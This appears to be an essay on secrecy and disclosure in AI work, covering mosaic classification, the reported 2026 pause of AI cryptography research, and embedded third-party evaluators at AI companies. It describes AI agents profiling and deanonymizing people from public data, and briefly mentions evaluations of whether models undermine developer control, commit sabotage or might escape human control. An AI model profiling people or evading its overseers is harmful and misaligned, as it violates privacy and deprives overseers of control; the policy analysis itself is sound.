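Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, tested an AI agent on 30 computer scientists who agreed to take part. The agent started with each person's name and main affiliation, searched the web, and used what it found to choose its next searches. Running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found about 96 facts per person in 21 minutes, and human checkers confirmed 93% of them. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, it found about 70 in five minutes. Human experts found about 15 in 18 minutes, all correct. The researchers put the agent's cost at less than $3 a person. Models without web access got almost nothing right, so the agent's success came from finding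 and combining public pages, not from what the models had memorised.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that academics are easy targets because they leave so many public records. The totals also include facts that appeared outright on a web page. But the study describes how a true mosaic could work. An anonymous user posts an acceptance email for a first paper, with the names blacked out. The platform displays the user's city, which has only one university, and the conference publishes a list of papers with their authors and affiliations. Together, these details can reveal who the user is, but this inference would fail if the platform hid the city.

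*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that identified pseudonymous people. The agent worked out who users of the technology forum Hacker News were from their profiles and comments, with few false matches, a task that would take a dedicated human investigator hours. It also identified people who had taken part in interviews with an Anthropic chatbot. The researchers conclude that obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous users.

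Neither study tested whether an agent can combine technical papers into a method that works. That is harder, because an agent can often confirm a person's identity on another web page, whereas confirming that a training method works takes an experiment. However, Chen and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, and those available in December 2026 are much stronger.

Such agents strengthen the mosaic argument if the government is still keeping one of the pieces secret, because officials can no longer hope that a busy foreign analyst will overlook the connection once that piece comes out. If every piece is already public, the argument is much weaker. A foreign intelligence service can run the agent for a few dollars, so classifying the combination would mostly keep it from Americans who obey the rules.

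A compilation that experts have checked is an exception. At 93% accuracy, about seven of the agent's 96 facts are wrong, and an outsider doesn't know which seven. One wrong step in a technical recipe could waste months. A government list of the public methods that work together could therefore still be worth protecting, as the Livermore bibliography was.

### A test for mosaic claims

An official who wants to withhold an unclassified item because of what it might reveal when combined with other items should first write the inference in one sentence. For Heron-2, the sentence might be "The chip count, chip speed and length of the run show that training took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations." "A rival could learn about our methods" is too vague, because nobody could check it.

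The official then has to show that the inference is new. If the project has already published the total, or one of the three documents gives it, there is no secret to protect. The inference also has to be harmful enough to classify in its own right. Heron-2's total meets that standard, but a figure that was merely interesting to a journalist would not.

Next, the official should show that an adversary couldn't easily draw the inference from what is already public, but could once the new item came out. Finally, the official should name the single item that the project could withhold to prevent the inference. The chip count is already in a purchasing notice, and the paper on chip speeds is useful to other engineers. The length of the run is of little use to anyone except a rival, so the project should ask its engineers not to mention it and publish the rest.

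The project could check these last two answers with a small version of the Nth Country Experiment. It would give an AI agent saved copies of everything already public and ask how much computing power the training run took, then repeat the test with the length of the run included. If the agent gets the right total in one of 20 attempts without the length and in 17 of 20 with it, the length is clearly worth withholding. If the agent gets the total right in 15 of 20 attempts without the length, people can probably already work out the secret from public material.

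The agent should work on a secure computer, because its answer may be classified and its web searches could show outsiders what the project is worried about. Unlike the testers, an adversary doesn't know the right answer. Dobson and Selden had to wait for Frank to tell them that their bomb would work. So an attempt should count as a success only if the agent settles on the right total, not if it lists the total among ten guesses. Models keep improving, so the project would need to repeat the test each time it updates its guide.

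Sometimes withholding one item isn't enough. A rival might also estimate Heron-2's total from the data centre's electricity use, so the project would have to hide its monthly electricity figures as well as the length of the run. If there are a dozen ways to estimate the total, and some depend on records held by a power company or a city, the official should assume that rivals can learn it and should concentrate on protecting the training method.

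## Testing the procedure on AI research into breaking encryption

In the autumn of 2026, US officials had to decide how much secrecy to impose on AI research into the mathematics of encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. AI companies were making fast progress in this research. A practical attack on a common encryption method could let criminals empty bank accounts and let spies read messages they had been collecting for years. The NSA had two interests in such an attack, because the agency breaks other countries' codes and helps protect American ones.

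### The pause and the proposed rules

Some of the research was public. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. Neither attack affected a working system. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere.

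Other results stayed private. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected. The companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause it.

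On December 2, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and it wrote of a "significant threat". The same day, the NSA and two other agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two statements. The fuller text in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) makes them easier to reconcile, because the NSA was describing the discoveries and quantum computing together.

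Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted officials on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They didn't name any affected algorithm or announce a pause.

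Reuters then reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Its story, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), also describes rules the NSA was considering. Under these rules, people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would see significant code-breaking results first, and commercial users would be less able to use AI to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

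The companies, the US agencies and British officials have confirmed that the discoveries exist. Reports of the pause and the proposed rules rely on anonymous sources, and the NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closest to confirming the government's role. He said on a podcast that code-breaking was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees it.

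Constantin (2026), in *NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports*, traces the story through four news outlets, whose accounts of the pause differ:

- One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had been holding off since October, and both said Google stopped in November. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied.
- The New York Times described a request to halt the work and confine anything further to a small team coordinating with the NSA, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.
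- The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using AI on problems that might break cryptography, as quoted in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026).

Anthropic also published papers on November 30 about lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Either its pause did not cover publishing finished work, or it was only partial.

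### Earlier attempts to control cryptography

In July 1977, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer, writing as a private citizen, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that publishing cryptography papers might break arms export law. At a conference that October, Martin Hellman of Stanford followed legal advice and presented his students' work for them. The government prosecuted nobody. In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the export rules were unconstitutional where they required private scientists to get approval before disclosing their own cryptographic ideas.

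That April, the Patent Office had used the Invention Secrecy Act to impose a secrecy order on George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had invented a cipher device. He and his university protested, and the government lifted the order in June. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, argued publicly in 1979 that unrestricted publication could harm national security, and he called for some legal controls. In 1981, a panel of the American Council on Education settled on a milder, voluntary system in which researchers would send papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask for changes but not insist on them. Davida sat on the panel and dissented.

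In the 1990s, the dispute moved to software. The government controlled strong encryption programs as munitions, and Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, needed a licence to publish the code of one. He sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a trial judge ruled that source code is speech. In 1999 an appeals panel agreed, by two votes to one, that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, because officials had too much discretion and applicants couldn't get a prompt review by a judge. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it doesn't bind later judges, though it shows how they may reason. The government loosened its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing.

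Two discoveries of essentially the same encryption method suggest how long secrets in this field last. By 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, had realised that two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT independently found essentially the same method in 1977. GCHQ concealed its earlier discovery until 1997, but it had the method to itself for only about four years.

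An attack method stayed secret for much longer. In 1974, IBM researchers designing what became the US Data Encryption Standard discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful technique for breaking ciphers, and kept it secret after talking to the NSA. Academics published it about 16 years later. IBM had strengthened its own cipher against the technique, but in the meantime other designers kept proposing ciphers that it could break. Few people outside government worked on such problems in 1974, whereas several companies now have models that can work on them, so a new attack would probably stay secret for less time.

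### What the law covers

The proposed rules are weakest on legal power. The companies paid for the research and own the results, so no official can classify those results, even if the NSA sees them first. The agency could classify only its own assessment of a weakness.

The government could require clearances by contracting with the companies to do the research for the NSA. Otherwise it would need a new law. To stop a particular publication, it would probably have to persuade a judge that the harm would be direct and immediate, and a company could cite the agencies' own finding of no immediate and widespread threat. The government would have a much easier case for stopping publication of a tested program for breaking into banks that had not yet replaced their encryption.

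Informal pressure may matter more than either route. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and says it is unclear why officials keep this oversight secret. A company that needs the NSA's goodwill to launch a product may agree to requests that have no legal basis. Such requests are quick, but no judge reviews them, and outsiders can't tell when they have expired.

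### Funding and unclassified controls

NSDD-189 doesn't protect the companies' research, because the government didn't fund it. The directive would protect a university mathematician's research on the same problem if a federal grant funded it.

A working attack would meet three of the Corson panel's four criteria for control, since the field is moving fast, the military uses are direct and the advantage could be large and immediate. The fourth criterion is that the United States, perhaps along with friendly countries that are equally careful, is the only source. That is doubtful, because one of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. General results in number theory would usually fail the military advantage criterion too.

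Export law may already restrict some of the findings. The Commerce Department controls technology for defeating encryption as well as encryption itself, and the companies can't claim their methods are public. They might need a licence to send the details to some cryptographers abroad, although existing exceptions cover much of what they share with their own staff. A clearance rule would be harsher. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work.

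The government could protect its own list of vulnerable products as CUI and still send it to the uncleared engineers who will do most of the repairs.

### Which parts to withhold

The case for restriction is strongest for the details of a practical attack on systems that have not yet been fixed. Other parts of the same discovery help defenders more than attackers, so a sensible division might look like this:

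| Part | Use to defenders | Use to attackers | Until repairs are done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of a weakness | Start planning replacements | Start looking for it | Public |
| Affected algorithms | Choose what to replace first | Know where to look | Public, with instructions |
| Cost of the attack | Judge the urgency | Judge whether to build it | Rough range public |
| Method | Check it and look for related flaws | Build the attack | Selected cryptographers |
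| Working code | Test repairs | Attack at once | A few testers |

The number of steps an attack takes largely determines the damage that an official could describe. The best general attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve, a common basis for encryption keys, takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. A new attack that took 2<sup>100</sup> steps would be 268 million times faster, but a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. The same machine would finish a 2<sup>70</sup>-step attack in about 20 minutes. Cryptographers would call the curve weaker than expected in both cases, but only the 2<sup>70</sup>-step attack would justify emergency secrecy.

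Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that neither the companies nor the government has revealed which kind of weakness they found. An official with access to the findings would know, and should have to include the figure in the reason for classification.

### What stopping the research costs

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports caution about disclosure but opposes slowing discovery. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that people can trust a code only after experts have tried hard to break it. She also doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain a mathematical discovery. She discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the companies under pressure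 from the NSA still cited her argument in their statement.

Castro (2026) makes a similar case in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, citing the Clipper chip, whose flaw an outsider exposed. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. Goldwasser and Castro disagree with the NSA about whether the research should continue, but neither wants companies to publish dangerous attacks immediately.

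The pause could do the most harm to the new encryption standards. Chen reportedly put lattice problems, among others, off limits. The NSA is telling everyone to move quickly to standards based on lattices, so it needs the strongest models to attack those standards now, before banks and armies depend on them. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking encryption, because the world was already replacing its encryption.

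A smaller group would also find it harder to check results. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone can verify a complete attack, like the one on HAWK, by running the code. A modest speed-up, like the one against AES, is harder to confirm. A computer can check a formal proof, but experts often still have to check that the theorem describes the real cipher.

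One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic lost nearly two months. If Chinese developers are 90 days behind and kept working, the pause could have erased about two-thirds of the lead. The best argument for pausing is the risk of theft, since China can't steal a discovery that nobody has made. That could justify a pause of a few weeks while a company secures its computers and limits who can see the results. It is a poor reason for an indefinite halt, because other countries may make the discovery themselves.

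### What readers pieced together

Outsiders began guessing the secret within hours. The NSA's advisory told operators to look for certain algorithms, including elliptic curves other than the large curves P-384 and P-521. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that this singled out the popular 256-bit curves and concluded that they were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He also inferred that the attack ran on ordinary computers, because the agency mentioned no breakthrough in quantum computing.

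This inference could be wrong. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) points out that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm of each type, so leaving one out doesn't mean it is insecure. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and told people to assume the worst about two large families of codes. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) notes that he later retreated to advising them to follow the NSA's guidelines. The rumours had become more specific by December 5, according to *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026), but nobody had confirmed them.

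Valsorda's inference was new, and an official could state it in one sentence, so it passes the first parts of the test for a mosaic claim. But preventing it would have meant withholding the NSA's list, which operators needed to find their vulnerable systems. A rival could also learn from the inference only where to look, not the method. Compilation therefore gives the agency a reason to word its advice carefully, but little reason to control research elsewhere.

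The vagueness also did harm. Johnson describes increasingly dire speculation online, and Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, reports that bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, lost more than 20% of its value. Once the guess about 256-bit curves was circulating, confirming or denying it would probably have helped defenders more than attackers.

### Waiting until systems are repaired

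Delayed disclosure could provide most of the needed protection without classification. In 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones. Software companies prepared repairs in secret and released them together that July. Kaminsky hoped to withhold the details for about a month, but others worked them out and they leaked after 13 days. By then, users could at least install the repairs, and none of the companies' engineers had needed a security clearance to prepare them.

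Replacing cryptography takes longer than installing a software update. Governments had set deadlines running to 2035, according to *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to convert their systems by the first half of 2027, and US national security systems face a deadline on January 1, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). If the companies waited until every old machine had been converted, they might never publish. They could instead agree on a publication date, or on a measure such as the share of web traffic using the new encryption, and review it every few months.

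Delaying publication until the old encryption is replaced doesn't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. The cryptographer Michele Mosca uses three numbers to describe the problem: x, the years a message must stay secret; y, the years needed to replace the old encryption; and z, the years until an adversary has the attack. If x + y is greater than z, some messages will become readable while they are still sensitive. Suppose diplomatic messages need ten years of secrecy and the replacement takes three. Publishing the method as soon as the replacement is finished would expose recorded messages sent just before the switch, which must stay secret for almost ten more years.

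Classification would help with those messages only until someone else found the attack. The companies could get much the same benefit by withholding the method for longer and publishing only which algorithms to abandon. Selected cryptographers from outside the companies, including foreigners, could check the work in the meantime.

Who hears about a weakness first also matters. Soghoian told Reuters that nobody knows whether the NSA's "sword or the shield" is in charge, and Castro recalls that the agency secretly influenced a NIST standard for generating keys, which NIST later withdrew. If the NSA alone heard first, it could be tempted to use the weakness before warning anyone. Companies could reduce that risk by telling NIST and the government's civilian cyber defenders at the same time as the NSA. The NSA could still classify its own work based on the finding, such as a list of foreign networks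 that the attack would open.

A voluntary delay would not stop a company that refused to wait, and neither a delay nor a clearance rule would stop a laboratory in another country.

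## Getting secret work checked and released

Selected cryptographers could check an attack on encryption while its details stay secret, and most closed work in an AI project needs a similar arrangement. Governments and AI companies have tried panels of cleared scientists, rival teams, evaluators who work inside the organisation, and paired secret and public reports.

### Panels of cleared scientists

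JASON, which advised NSF on research security in 2019, also does secret work. Most of its members are professors with clearances who spend several weeks each summer on questions from government agencies. Their careers don't depend on the programmes they review, so they can be blunt.

In 2006, JASON reviewed secret studies by Livermore and Los Alamos of how the plutonium cores of American warheads age. The NNSA had assumed that the cores would last 45 to 60 years, which supported building a new factory to replace them. JASON concluded that most types would last at least a century. The NNSA published an unclassified version of the review, and the factory looked much less urgent.

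The agency that pays for a study largely decides what JASON sees and whether the public can read the report. It can also stop paying, as the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, did in 2002 after JASON refused to admit members DARPA had proposed. Another Pentagon office took over the funding but ended its contract in 2019, and the NNSA had to replace it. A panel for a secret AI project would need a budget that the project doesn't control and the right to choose some of its own questions. It would also have to meet more than once a summer, because the project might train a model and start using it between meetings.

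### Rival teams

A second team inside the government can see more than a visiting panel and can work all year. Federal law requires each nuclear weapons laboratory to set up "red teams", which include experts from the other laboratories, to challenge its yearly assessment of the warheads. The laboratory's director has to summarise their findings in a report to the secretaries of energy and defence. The secretaries can add comments but must pass the report to the President unchanged, so they can't remove an objection. The President then sends it to Congress, but the public doesn't see the classified findings.

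An AI project could copy this rule for its safety cases. Hastings-Woodhouse would also separate the staff who estimate the risk of a catastrophe from those who manage it. She proposes a channel for dissent, which could have helped Woodruff at Livermore. A surrogate would argue the case so that the person who raised it could stay anonymous. The channel would have to settle the disagreement as well as record it.

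A rival team fails if it is too close to the people it checks, or if its members were chosen for their opinions. In 1976 the CIA gave a group of outside hardliners, known as Team B, the same secret evidence on Soviet forces that its own analysts had. Team B found no sign that the Soviet Union had a new way of detecting submarines without sound, and suggested that the lack of evidence might mean the system was already in use. Newspapers soon reported Team B's alarming conclusions without the secret evidence, so few readers could judge those conclusions.

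### Evaluators inside a company

AI companies gave some outsiders much deeper access in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had "employee-like access". Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. Evaluators would see that material and publish their conclusions.

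Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks, and lets them use internal tools much as its own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it decides what falls into them.

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows what such terms can mean in practice. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment and that its staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic redacted heavily under a right that METR describes as covering any non-public information, which sounds broader than a few set categories. But METR could disclose that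 Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

An earlier agreement gave Anthropic greater formal powers, letting it veto a METR review or redact any part of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that Anthropic made no redactions. The reviewers had read only the company's internal risk report, so there were fewer secrets they could have revealed. Deeper access may therefore lead to more redaction, even when evaluators have stronger rights.

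OpenAI has moved in the same direction, though less far. In June, its communications and legal staff still had to approve what METR (2026) wrote about the GPT-5.6 Sol model. In November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which publish their own findings. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* let the company redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

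The terms differ among the four. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can remove even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to consulting than to outside review.

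Transluce has six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions:

- OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides on each request for more access.
- Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models.
- Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.
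- The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full, unredacted findings.

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its pilot doesn't provide it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seemed free to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

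By December, Apollo was saying its access was too narrow for a credible assessment. Its head of research said OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*). Apollo could say this publicly because it had insisted on the right to describe the limits on its access.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the bank examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners apply rules that regulators have developed over decades. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. If experts still disagree about what the evidence means, an evaluator's verdict can't resolve much of that disagreement unless the evidence is released with it.

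A good report may also fail to bring about any change. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* covers 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. It found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 findings of significant risk, or 86%. Some companies may have fixed problems without announcing it. There would be even less public evidence of how a secret project responded, so its leaders should have to answer each serious finding in writing.

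### Evaluators inside a secret project

In a classified project, the officials who redact an evaluator's report may work for the leaders it criticises. Companies have the same conflict of interest, but they can usually only sue an evaluator who breaks a confidentiality agreement, whereas a cleared evaluator who reveals classified information can go to prison, even years after leaving the project. A project that promises not to veto reports could still block one by classifying every page.

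Most of the company terms could still work with some changes:

| Term in the 2026 agreements | What a classified project would need |
|---|---|
| Employee-like access | Clearances, and a need-to-know that covers the whole project |
| The company approves assessors | Another agency chooses and clears them, so that the project can't reject its critics |
| No veto | An official outside the project decides what to classify, by a deadline |
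| Redactions within set categories | Each redaction cites a row of the classification guide |
| Assessors can describe their limits | The guide lists such statements as unclassified |
| Conversations with employees | Staff can talk to evaluators without telling their managers |
| A board committee gets the full report | The intelligence committees of Congress get it unchanged |

An evaluator's right to describe the limits of her review is the easiest to keep and may be the most valuable. For example, she could write that she was unable to confirm that the project's monitoring works, because the project refused her the test records. That sentence would help a legislator decide what to ask next while giving a foreign intelligence service almost nothing. Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal-only models would be a bad term to copy, because it could cover nearly everything a secret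 project builds.

### Paired reports

A project can also write two reports from the same evidence, a full one for cleared readers and a shorter one for the public. The project's own officials usually control the public version, and they may make it more reassuring than the full one without stating anything false.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the speedup might plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read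 only the public report would have had less reason to suspect this.

Sponsors of a review can also cast doubt on an unwelcome public summary by pointing to the classified report behind it. In 2009 an unclassified JASON summary reported that existing methods could keep American warheads working for decades. The NNSA replied that some findings gave a different impression when read without the classified report, which outsiders couldn't see.

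The best remedy is an independent reader who has seen both the secret and public versions. Anthropic gave METR (2026) the unredacted report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might commit sabotage, and METR judged the redactions against four criteria, including their scope. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had access to five passages missing from the public report. A government project could also require every numbered conclusion in the secret version to appear in the public one, either with the same statement of confidence or as a numbered blank.

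### Moving a result from secret to open

A result can stay secret for years after everyone has stopped worrying about it because nobody has the job of releasing it. Under Obama's order, information is declassified automatically on a set date or when a specified event occurs. Staff know the date in advance, but somebody has to watch for an event such as the release of a comparable open model. Even after declassification, the document usually needs separate approval for public release. The project could keep a calendar of end dates and give one official 30 days after each to publish the result or explain why not.

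New papers go through prepublication review, in which officials check a manuscript for secrets before the author can show it to anyone without a clearance. Many cleared people promise to submit their writing, and the promise can last for life. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government didn't claim in court that the book contained classified information, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the government could take his earnings from it.

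In the *Marchetti* case of 1972, the Fourth Circuit thought the CIA should take no more than 30 days to review a manuscript. Many reviews have taken far longer. Five former officials sued over the delays and vague standards, and the same court rejected their case in 2021. An AI project therefore has to set its own limits. It might allow ten working days for papers on subjects that the guide lists as open and 30 days for the rest. Approving papers automatically after the deadline would be risky, because one overlooked paragraph could reveal a working attack. If a review runs past the deadline, the paper could go to a senior official outside the project, who would have ten days to release it or classify specific passages.

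Anyone with authorised access to classified information can also formally challenge its classification if they believe in good faith that it is wrong. Obama's order forbids retaliation and requires an impartial official or panel to review the challenge. The agency should respond within 60 days. If it hasn't responded within 120, the challenger can go to the interagency appeals panel, which has a long backlog. The procedure doesn't cover documents that require prepublication review, so a researcher can't use it to contest a decision to block her own paper. She could still challenge the entry in the classification guide or the earlier report that the reviewers relied on.

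Staff rarely challenge classification decisions, but a fair number of challenges succeed. ISOO counted 402 challenges in fiscal 2012, and agencies overturned the classification at least in part in about a third of them. The government made about 95 million derivative classification decisions that year, or roughly 240,000 for each challenge. These figures are old, but they suggest that many mistakes go unchallenged. They don't show that a third of all secrets are unjustified, because people probably challenge only the decisions that look most doubtful. An engineer has little to gain from a dispute with the office that controls her clearance, so the project could let staff file challenges anonymously through the surrogate whom Hastings-Woodhouse proposes.

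Officials can use the results at each scheduled review of the guide. If reviewers blocked six papers under one row and four of those decisions were later reversed, the row probably needs rewriting.

### Signs that the line has drifted

A project can become more secretive without anyone changing the guide, through small delays and cautious readings of its rows. An inspector general outside the project could watch for signs such as these:

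- Safety papers take longer to approve than announcements of new capabilities.
- Officials classify a result after it has embarrassed them. A score that circulated unmarked for six weeks and became Secret the day after a reporter called needs an explanation.
- The public version of a report sounds surer than the secret one.
- Officials keep extending the same end dates.
- The project refuses a growing share of evaluators' requests for access.
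- Nobody files a challenge, or researchers stop submitting papers.

Some of these have innocent explanations. A safety paper may take longer because it includes details of an attack, so the inspector should compare it with a capability announcement of similar length and sensitivity. Suppose she matches eight pairs and the safety paper took longer in every one. If both kinds were equally likely to be slower, that would happen by chance one time in 256. With two or three pairs, she couldn't conclude much.

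She would also need records that nobody can alter afterwards. For every result, the project should log when staff first circulated it, when somebody first marked it, who asked for the marking and which row they cited. Even if the results stay secret, she could publish the number of papers submitted, the typical wait and the share refused. The halt to CAISI's reports would have shown up in such figures within a few months, without a leak to a newspaper.
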